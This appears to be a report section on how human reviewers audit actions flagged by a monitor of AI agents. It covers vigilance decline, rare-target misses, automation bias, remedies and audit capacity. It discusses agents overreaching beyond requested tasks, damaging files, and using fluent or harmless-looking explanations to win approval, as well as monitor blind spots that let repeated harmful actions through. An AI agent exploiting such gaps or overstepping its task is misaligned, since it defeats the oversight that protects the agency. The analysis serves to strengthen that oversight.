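Suppose that each flagged action arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful actions usually arouse more suspicion than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves with different centers. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between those centers divided by the curves' shared standard deviation. The decision criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer judges an action harmful. If she raises it, she flags fewer harmless actions as harmful but misses more harmful ones.

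Sensitivity can be calculated from two rates. The catch rate is the probability that a reviewer recognizes a harmful action when auditing it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that she wrongly condemns. Then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. For a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions and condemns 5% of harmless ones, d′ is 1.282 − (−1.645), or about 2.93.

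Instructions and feedback can change a reviewer's criterion for flagging a problem, but a reviewer who has lost sensitivity needs rest, more time or better tools. *Beyond detection rate* argues that detection rates alone do not distinguish these two causes. An agency that tests its reviewers should therefore record their false alarms as well as the problems they catch.

### What actually declines

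Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what causes the vigilance decrement. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people became less willing to report a target, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that people became worse at detecting one. The two studies used tasks that ran at very different speeds. Raja Parasuraman later concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came about 2.5 seconds apart or less and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

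A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues suggested that the problem was much wider. Sensitivity fell during the session in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered, which came from 42 studies. Klein and Feltmate give the average effect size as 0.71, which is fairly large.

Some of that decline may come from how sensitivity is calculated. People in these experiments often make almost no false alarms. If they become more cautious, they detect fewer targets, but their false alarms can barely decrease, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that didn't happen. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words that included some tempting wrong answers, the names of other creatures. When they compared only the responses to real targets and tempting wrong answers, they found that people had become more cautious but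 no less able to tell the two apart.

Klein and Feltmate think Thomson and colleagues go too far in dismissing sensitivity losses, though they accept that some measured losses are artifacts. They also describe a third possibility, that people sometimes stop looking altogether. The evidence for a loss of sensitivity in one large dataset disappeared when a reanalysis allowed for such lapses.

A real loss of sensitivity could still matter. John Swets reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and found that significant drops in sensitivity were around 20%. For the reviewer above, that would lower d′ from 2.93 to 2.34. If she still flagged 5% of harmless actions, the share of harmful actions she caught would fall from 90% to about 76%.

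### Why it declines

According to resource theory, sustained attention uses up limited mental resources, so performance should fall faster when there is more to process. In underload theory, the cause is boredom, and lapses should be worst when little is happening.

A third explanation is that people begin a session expecting more targets than there are, then report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this account of why people become more cautious. This is worrying for AI audits because the adjustment is a sensible response to experience that even a well-rested reviewer would make.

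In the newest of these accounts, Joshua Rubinstein proposes that people save effort during long inspections by working faster and reporting fewer targets. He developed the account for inspection tasks, in which people tend to speed up over time rather than slow down as they do in classic vigilance experiments.

Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover every case of declining attention, which seems right. The most useful evidence for auditing comes from professional inspectors.

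### Screeners and radiologists at work

The European Union limits continuous X-ray screening of airport baggage to 20 minutes, after which the screener takes a 10-minute break or moves to another job. The limit seems to come from vigilance research, not from studies of baggage screening.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to 60 minutes at a time over four months, while 19 others kept to the usual 20-minute limit. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The airport's software inserted pictures of weapons and other threats into some of the X-ray images, so the researchers could measure how many each screener caught.

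The two groups did equally well, catching 85.5% and 85.7% of the planted threats. Among the screeners with longer sessions, the catch rate fell over time only when they inspected many images per minute. They also got faster as a session went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search.

That pattern fits Rubinstein's account better than it fits boredom, which should have done the most harm when work was slow. But the measure of workload was images screened per minute, which partly depends on how much the screener hurries. Carelessness could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of heavy work.

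The longer sessions also averaged only about 35 minutes, and screeners could stop when they felt tired. In a survey, they said on average that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that the best session length was 32 minutes. The results support sessions of 30 to 40 minutes much better than sessions of a full hour.

An earlier airport study, which Buser and colleagues summarize, found a clearer decline when screeners worked quickly. Among those inspecting more than 5.4 images a minute, the catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes, and to 87% after 30. The rate held steady at slower speeds.

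Longer tests give mixed results. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007), certified screeners inspected 1,000 images over about four hours. Over time they caught fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms, but their ability to tell threats from harmless items stayed the same, so they had become more cautious about reporting threats.

Radiologists may sustain their attention better. Health Imaging reported on a randomized British trial, by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, in which the accuracy of people reading mammograms did not decline over the day. Having two readers go through the same batch in different orders, so that each would be freshest for different images, did not help.

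One likely reason for the difference from Mackworth's clock is that a mammogram stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, while experts in screening jobs decide when to move on to the next image. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) similarly distinguish scenes the searcher controls from scenes that change on their own.

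Military jobs differ in whether a person can look at the material again. A drone crew watching live video can miss someone who crosses the picture in two seconds, so a long watch should produce a decline much like the one Mackworth found. An analyst studying a satellite photograph can look again, as can a security analyst with a queue of alerts. The reviewer of an agent's log is closer to these two analysts because she can reread any line.

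### Rare targets

Rereading helps only if the reviewer thinks there may be something to find. People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, a tendency called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated it by asking people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. When tools were rare, people also decided much more quickly that an image contained none.

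The effect has since appeared in many kinds of search, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists road hazards, baggage, mammograms and skin lesions among them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that people look directly at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare, which may help explain the effect.

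Training does not remove the prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just learned the job. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found it in experienced radiologists. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a test session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in that session. Some of the gap may be due to people trying harder when tested.

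People miss very rare targets even more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect* used records from a game in which players search X-rayed bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI agent can do harm in many ways, such as copying files to the wrong place or weakening a security setting, so each kind of harmful action may be very rare even if harmful actions as a group are fairly common.

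*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overall estimate of how rare targets affect people searching for them, based on 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Novices and professionals did not reliably differ. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in willingness, so the true average may be lower.

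Feedback after every decision made the shift larger, probably because when almost everything is harmless, the feedback mostly confirms that "nothing here" was the right answer. Without feedback, people are less sure how rare the targets are. In an audit, a supervisor who tells reviewers each time that an approval was correct could therefore make them more likely to approve.

### If one flagged action in 1,000 is harmful

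Suppose that one flagged action in 1,000 is harmful, and take the reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions and condemns 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 flagged actions, 100 are harmful and she catches 90. The other 99,900 are harmless and she condemns 4,995 of them. The share of condemned actions that really are harmful is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%.

So more than 98% of the actions she flags are harmless, although she is quite good at the job. At 24 audits a day, she would see about one harmful action every 42 working days. Over the same period she would wrongly flag about 50 harmless ones, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

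The analysts she keeps interrupting will complain, and she will probably raise her criterion. The table shows what happens if she does while her sensitivity stays at 2.93, assuming the bell curves describe her judgement reasonably well.

| Harmless actions condemned | Harmful actions caught | Total condemned per 100,000 | Share of condemned that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5,085 | 1.8% |
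| 1% | 73% | 1,072 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 143 | 30% |

The reviewer in the bottom row misses more than half of the harmful actions, yet she is by far the best of the three when judged by complaints. She rarely accuses anyone, and nearly a third of her accusations are correct.

How high the criterion should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Fifty false alarms may be acceptable to catch one leak if condemning an action only prompts a colleague to check it, but may not be if it shuts down an agent that a military operation depends on. An agency could allow a verdict such as "needs a second look", so that a reviewer with a weak suspicion doesn't have to choose between approving an action and condemning it.

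The example also depends heavily on the monitor. If one flagged action in 50 were harmful, the same reviewer would be right about 27% of the time when she called an action harmful. A better monitor therefore makes harmful actions less rare in her queue and her verdicts more useful, even if her skill doesn't change.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks help in classic vigilance tasks. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of responses.

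The evidence of a decline is weaker in baggage screening. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), one group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of simulated screening and another worked for an hour without stopping. Performance did not decline in either group, though those who took breaks felt less distress. Another simulation, with novices, found no difference between ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks and breaks whenever people wanted. Metal inspectors who worked at their own pace for four hours, taking breaks when they chose, also showed no significant change.

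For an agency that struggles to keep its reviewers, less distress is a good enough reason to schedule breaks. The agency should probably let reviewers choose when to take them, because a reviewer who stops in the middle of an audit has to reconstruct the task when she returns.

Rotation is harder to assess because airports usually combine it with breaks. Both groups in Buser and colleagues' study changed jobs or rested after each session, so the study can't isolate the effect of rotation. On a classified network, a reviewer can rotate only among the compartments she has been admitted to. But she could alternate audits with training new colleagues or improving the monitor's settings, both of which need doing anyway.

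Neither measure is likely to reduce the prevalence effect much, because harmful actions are still as rare in the queue when a reviewer returns from a break.

### Planted test items

Airports insert fictional threats into bag images partly to make threats less rare. In Buser and colleagues' study, about 2.2% of the images contained a fictional threat. After a screener decided on such an image, the system immediately revealed the fictional threat, and staff screened the bag again in case it also held a real one.

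Briefly raising the number of targets can improve detection. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how new screeners in the 2013 study searched five sets of bags, with threats common only in the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

Other remedies have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier series of seven experiments tested remedies such as putting two searchers on the same task, forcing people to respond more slowly and mixing in more common targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. In an audit, if the reviewer's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 10% and her catch rate stayed the same,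 the share of her accusations that were correct would fall to about 0.9%.

Planted items may also help only with the kinds of harm they resemble. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people searching for rare letters missed fewer of them when known targets were added, with feedback. But when people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often that letter appeared among the planted targets. Planting only suspicious file copies might not make an agency's reviewers better at spotting altered code.

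*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every image. Planted items could still be the better choice for an agency with few cleared people. At the airport's rate, they would take up about 2% of the audit budget, while a second reviewer for every action would halve the number of actions the team could cover.

Each planted agent action takes a lot of work to make, though. An airport can paste a picture of a knife into an X-ray image, but a planted action needs a believable instruction, a log of earlier steps and files that a reviewer can open, and someone admitted to the compartment has to prepare them. A burst of twenty at 15 minutes each would take five hours, so bursts are practical only for simple checks.

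### Productive hours in a shift

The table divides the six hours a day from the earlier estimate into work and breaks in three ways. The first uses a half-hour break like the one Mackworth tested, the second follows the European rule, and the third uses the longest sessions that Buser and colleagues recommend.

| Work and break | Auditing per shift | 15-minute audits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes on, 30 off | 3 hours | 12 |
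| 20 minutes on, 10 off | 4 hours | 16 |
| 40 minutes on, 10 off | 4.8 hours | 19 |

Four hours is a reasonable figure for planning. A team with mostly varied cases might manage nearly five, especially if it schedules meetings to serve as breaks. Three hours would be safer for people who spend the day on near-identical checks. None of these patterns comes from a trial of people auditing AI agents, so the range is a judgement and could be too high or too low.

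The vigilance decrement probably applies only weakly to this work. Even at five minutes per check, a reviewer makes one decision in the time that a busy screener makes 27. The reviewer also moves between reading, checking permissions and writing, which should break the monotony. Skimming is the exception, because scrolling through a long log at 20 lines a minute while remembering what normal lines look like is close to the conditions that Parasuraman found most harmful. Reading a log is also mentally harder than watching a dial, and experiments on simple targets are weak evidence of how long people can reason well.

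The prevalence effect is more likely to carry over, because it appears in experts and with images that people can study for as long as they like. But nearly all the evidence concerns objects people can recognize on sight, and in the shipyard case, nothing in the three messages themselves looked like a threat. Having to write down reasons might keep the reviewer from approving too quickly, but she might also end up writing the same sentence every time.

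An agency could measure this by planting actions for reviewers to catch and comparing catch rates in the first and second halves of a session. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, it would need about 200 planted actions in each half. If one in every 45 audits covered a planted action, a headquarters with 100 reviewers each doing 16 audits a day would have enough results in a little over two weeks. The analyst's office, where three reviewers do a total of 150 audits a week, would need more than two years.

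## When do reviewers defer to the machine they are checking?

Even a well-rested reviewer may approve a harmful action because the monitor gave it only a modest score, or because the agent's explanation sounded reasonable. People can start deferring to software within an hour, and both experts and beginners do it. In one set of experiments, training made people less likely to follow bad advice but no better at noticing problems the software had missed.

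### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Following a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission, while missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it is an error of omission.

Both errors could happen in the shipyard case. Suppose the monitor attaches a note to the flagged copy that the three messages contain delivery dates for radio sets. If the reviewer approves the copy because of the note and never opens the third message, which is about encryption, she makes an error of commission. If the agent later deletes part of its search log and she misses the deletion because the monitor didn't flag it, she makes an error of omission.

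Fatigue can produce the same quick approvals, but it builds up over a session and also affects people who work without software, whereas automation bias can affect the first audit of the morning.

Automation bias is different from justified reliance. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" to distinguish it from ordinary use. If a monitor is nearly always right, a reviewer who ignored it would probably do worse. Her deference becomes a bias when she has better evidence available but uses the machine's output instead.

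Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that even the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because errors of omission have several causes and training doesn't address all of them. A reviewer who knows that the monitor usually flags deletions has some reason to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing was deleted. This inference may be sensible, but it can still lead her to miss an important deletion.

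### The flight-simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same job with and without an imperfect aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

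Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail but the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups had worked for the same length of time, so tiredness can't explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

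Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. An agency therefore shouldn't conclude that its reviewers would be better off with no monitor. But the extra errors came when the aid failed, and an agency most needs human reviewers to catch those failures.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%. Students who felt the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that telling reviewers how often the monitor is wrong won't be enough.

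*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. It found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. An agency could at least give its reviewers one audit at a time, with no other duties during those hours.

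### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) studied this problem in a military setting, testing 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the person then received an identification that the survey attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst. This advice was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer after seeing it.

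People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

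These figures measure reliance, which isn't always a mistake. Some of the advice was right, and someone who could barely see the aircraft had good reason to consider it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

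The cadets also responded more than the civilians to what the survey said about the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

This result is encouraging for an agency that plans to recruit reviewers with military training, but the experiment can't show that training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers from one course and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The experiment also covered only errors of commission.

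Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because some of the apparent rejections may come from people who already agreed with the advice. The comparison includes about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the advice should have contradicted the person's first answer in only around half of those rounds.

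### Approving what AI agents do

An experiment with a simulated AI assistant is closer to an audit. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise the assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on each action as it came up approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40%).

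Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group let through 60% of the overreaching actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the action when prompted. They faced about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but this reduction didn't improve their decisions.

The prompts described each action without recommending it, so the participants weren't following advice as the flight-simulator students were. They may have deferred to the agent's judgement about what the task needed, or thought the extra action was useful. Cleared experts should do better than people with no software background. Still, these people approved two in five overreaching actions in a session with only 18 decisions. The reviewer in the shipyard case must also judge whether the agent did more than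 the analyst asked.

In everyday use, many people stop deciding whether to approve each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the action clear, and some cases involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

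### How quickly deference sets in

People can start to defer before they have seen a long run of correct outputs. The volunteers in the aircraft surveys had never used the AI adviser, and the flight-simulator students flew for under 70 minutes after a short practice.

A good track record makes deference worse. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to an aid that worked correctly, then made it fail for the first time. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more than missing advice did. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Improving the monitor could therefore make reviewers worse at catching its remaining mistakes, though the total number of mistakes might still fall.

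The change also appears over months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved. The median reviewer did only 17 reviews, so for many the shift came within the equivalent of one or two days of audits. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during that period.

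Yu and colleagues also found that comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest, and they suspect reviewers were checking less. That is plausible, but a reviewer who approves a change also has less to comment on. The agents' code may also have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were correct.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds both gave people less time and obscured the aircraft more, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from time pressure.

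According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This matters for audits because an agent can always supply a fluent reason for what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers using harmless-looking summaries to win a reviewer's approval.

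Suppose a reviewer would catch 90% of harmful actions on her own, but the monitor wrongly reassures her about some of them. The table shows how deference could change her catch rate, using the rates at which three groups followed wrong advice.

| Group | Followed wrong advice | Catch rate if a fifth of harmful actions carry a wrong reassurance | Catch rate if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8% | 89% | 83% |
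| Comparable civilians | 18% | 87% | 74% |
| Flight-simulator students | 65% | 78% | 31% |

The gap between the cadets and the students is too large for military training alone to explain. The students received instructions while busy with a joystick, whereas the cadets had already answered when the advice arrived. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the table is only a rough guide to how much harm deference could do.

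### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and worsened because of an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

Automation bias is only part of that explanation. The software misidentified the aircraft, an engineering fault that would have existed whoever was at the controls. The organization chose to default to automated settings. As Kahn and colleagues point out, if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the procedures, not from any individual's bias.

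The crews also had little to check the machine against. In the first accident, the system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's accident report found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the electronic check for a friendly aircraft got no response. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system. Automation bias may explain why nobody questioned the classification in that minute, but an unbiased crew might well have fired too.

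Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can be just as deadly as wrongly deferring to it. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. So teaching reviewers to distrust the monitor in general would be a poor remedy for deference.

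An agency that finds bad approvals in its own records should look for the same mixture of causes. If it gives reviewers two minutes per flagged action and tells them to clear anything below a certain score, retraining them won't solve much.

### Remedies and their cost in reviewer time

Training is the cheapest remedy supported by direct evidence. In a second experiment, Skitka's team gave 144 students different instructions before they used the imperfect aid. Students who learned about errors of omission and commission followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

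Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training can't prevent automation bias. This experiment is consistent with that, since even the best-trained students followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. They also flew right after their training, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. But with half a day of training a year, each reviewer would do only about 16 fewer audits out of some 3,500, so the training is worth doing even if the benefit is modest.

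An agency could also have reviewers reach a provisional verdict before seeing the monitor's score and explanation. The aircraft surveys can't show how well this works, because every participant judged first. Judging first should help prevent errors of commission, since a reviewer who has already read the three messages knows what is in them when she sees a note describing them. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the most effective designs encourage independent verification.

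The reviewer knows that the monitor flagged every action in her queue. She also needs to know where to start in a log of tens of thousands of words. The agency could show her the flagged line but hide the monitor's score and the reasons for it until she has recorded a provisional verdict. If recording the verdict takes a minute, and a fifth of audits need five more minutes because the verdict and the score disagree, this adds an average of two minutes per audit.

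Requiring written reasons would add perhaps three minutes to the time reviewers already spend on documentation. The "Verify" prompt failed, which suggests that a tick box or free-text field won't achieve much. A more demanding form might ask which files the reviewer opened and what would have changed her mind. She couldn't answer honestly about the shipyard copy without having read the third message. Even so, this remedy has the least evidence behind it.

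A second reviewer is the most expensive option, and the benefit depends on how the two people work. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students who watched the same screen made just as many errors as students who worked alone. Automation bias also persisted in two-person crews in a parallel study of professional pilots.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 of every 100 harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about one of the 100 will get past both of them. But if the monitor's reassuring notes caused all ten misses, both reviewers may miss the same ten, in which case the second audit adds nothing. So the second reviewer should see neither the first one's verdict nor the monitor's score. She must also have access to the same compartments, and in the shipyard case only one reviewer in the office has that access.

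Yu and colleagues suggest checking on reviewers who approve many actions in a row. This requires almost no resources, but it will produce many false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Even a careful reviewer who rejects 5% of actions has a 36% chance of approving the next 20 in a row. Planting test items with deliberately misleading scores would measure deference better.

The table compares the extra time needed for a 15-minute audit and for four hours of auditing a day. The extra minutes are assumptions, except those for the second full audit.

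| Remedy | Average extra time per action | Actions audited per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16 |
| Half a day of training a year | a few seconds | 16 |
| Verdict before seeing the score | 2 minutes | 14 |
| Detailed written reasons | 3 minutes | 13 |
| Second reviewer for one action in five | 3 minutes | 13 |
| Second reviewer for every action | 15 minutes | 8 |

A team with few cleared people should probably start with the training and the provisional verdict, and save second reviewers for actions where a mistake would do the most harm. Using all of these measures, with a second reviewer for one action in five, would take 24 minutes per action, or ten actions a day, the same pace the hypothetical office started with.

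None of this does much about errors of omission. If the monitor never flags the deleted search log, the reviewer may not find it however carefully she checks the flagged copy. She has to spend some time on actions the monitor didn't flag, which leaves less time for the flagged ones.

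## What audit rate can a cleared team sustain?

Ten reviewers can complete about 160 audits a day if each one audits for four hours and an audit takes 15 minutes. If AI agents take 50,000 actions a day, the audit rate is 0.32%, and the team would catch a single harmful action slightly less than a quarter of the time. A small office can do much better, while a department-wide deployment would do much worse. All the inputs are illustrative. The audit times and daily auditing hours come from the earlier evidence on related jobs, and the deployment sizes come from the earlier estimate. Most of the other inputs are assumptions.

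### The capacity formula

A team's audit budget for one day is

audits per day = reviewers on duty × productive hours ÷ hours per audit.

"Reviewers on duty" means the people at work that day, who are fewer than those on the payroll. "Productive hours" means the hours each of them spends auditing, excluding breaks, meetings and handovers.

Suppose the monitor flags 1% of the 50,000 daily actions, or 500. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours. Each reviewer does four hours of review a day, so the agency needs 32 reviewers on duty (125 / 4 = 31.25, rounded up).

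If it has only ten, they complete 10 × 4 / 0.25 = 160 audits, enough to cover 32% of the flagged actions and 0.32% of all actions.

If the team put off the other 340 flags each day, the backlog would reach 6,800 after 20 working days. Clearing it would take the whole team more than eight weeks, and new flags would still be arriving. The agency has to let most of the 340 lapse or set the monitor to flag less. A lapsed flag still has some value, because an investigator can go back to it if something goes wrong later.

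The formula also covers only the initial review. When a reviewer judges an action harmful, somebody has to find out what happened. Suppose reviewers flag 5% of the actions they audit as harmful, nearly always mistakenly, and each flagged action takes an hour to investigate. If the same ten people do that work, each audit takes an average of 0.25 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.3 hours, and the audit budget falls from 160 to 133. The figures below optimistically assume that someone else does the follow-up.

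### The chance of catching one harmful action

For the team to catch a harmful action, the monitor has to flag it, a reviewer has to audit it, and the reviewer has to recognize the harm. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, the team picks flags to audit at random, and the catch rate is 80%. Then the chance is

0.90 × 0.32 × 0.80 = 0.23.

The 80% is a little below the 90% used earlier for a good reviewer, to allow for deference and the rarity of real problems.

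Out of 100 harmful actions, the monitor would miss 10. Of the other 90, reviewers would catch 23, wrongly approve 6, and never open 61. Most of the failures therefore come from a lack of reviewer time. Even if the monitor and the ten reviewers made no mistakes, the team would catch only 32 of the 100.

### Repeated harmful actions

An agent that does something harmful may do it more than once, which gives the team more chances. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one of *n* harmful actions is

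1 − (1 − 0.23)ⁿ.

The chance of catching at least one action is 73% for five actions and 93% for ten. On average, the first catch would come at about the fourth action. That may be soon enough if an agent is slowly collecting files over several weeks, but it is too late if each action sends a secret off the network.

The chances of catching each repeated act are probably not independent. An agent will probably do the same kind of thing each time, so a monitor that failed to flag the first file copy will probably miss the second. Reviewers who found the first explanation convincing may accept it again.

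The table compares independent chances with two less favorable cases. In the "fixed blind spots" column, the monitor always flags 90% of the *kinds* of harm and never flags the rest, and reviewers always recognize 80% of the kinds they see and never recognize the others. Only the choice of flags to audit is still random. In the last column, that choice is fixed too, because the team always audits the highest-scoring flags and this agent's actions get the same score every time.

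| Harmful actions | Independent chances | Fixed blind spots | Fixed blind spots and fixed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 41% | 39% | 23% |
| 5 | 73% | 62% | 23% |
| 10 | 93% | 70% | 23% |
| 20 | 99% | 72% | 23% |

If the blind spots are fixed, the chance of catching the agent can't exceed 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%, however often it offends. If selection is also fixed, repeated offenses don't raise the chance, because whatever let the first action through lets the rest through.

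The truth is probably somewhere between the first two columns for an agency that picks at least some of its audits at random. There is also an effect in the other direction, because an agency that catches an agent doing something harmful will presumably review everything else that agent did, and can then find harm that earlier audits missed.

### How long flags wait

The formula gives a daily total, but flags arrive unevenly. Eight might come in ten minutes, then none for half an hour. Reviewers with only just enough time for the day's flags will sit idle during the gaps and fall behind during the bursts.

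Queueing theory gives the average time a flagged action waits for a reviewer, under some standard assumptions. Applied to an audit team, the assumptions in Technion's *Lecture Markovian Queues Erlang C* are that flagged actions arrive at random, review times follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few long ones), no reviewer is idle while an action is waiting, and no action leaves the queue unreviewed.

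The average wait is then the chance that a new flag finds every reviewer busy, multiplied by the average wait of the flags that do have to wait:

average wait = *C* × time per audit ÷ (number of reviewers × share of time they are free).

The Erlang C formula, given in TU Berlin's *M/M/c, M/M/1/K, and Erlang Models*, supplies *C*, the chance that everyone is busy. If *c* is the number of reviewers and *A* is the average number of them at work on an audit, then

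*C* = *X* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! + *X*), where *X* = *A*^*c* / (*c*! × (1 − *A*/*c*)).

If two reviewers are busy 80% of the time, *A* is 1.6, *X* is 2.56 / (2 × 0.2) = 6.4, and *C* is 6.4 / (1 + 1.6 + 6.4) = 71%. With 15-minute audits, the average wait is 0.71 × 15 / (2 × 0.2), or about 27 minutes.

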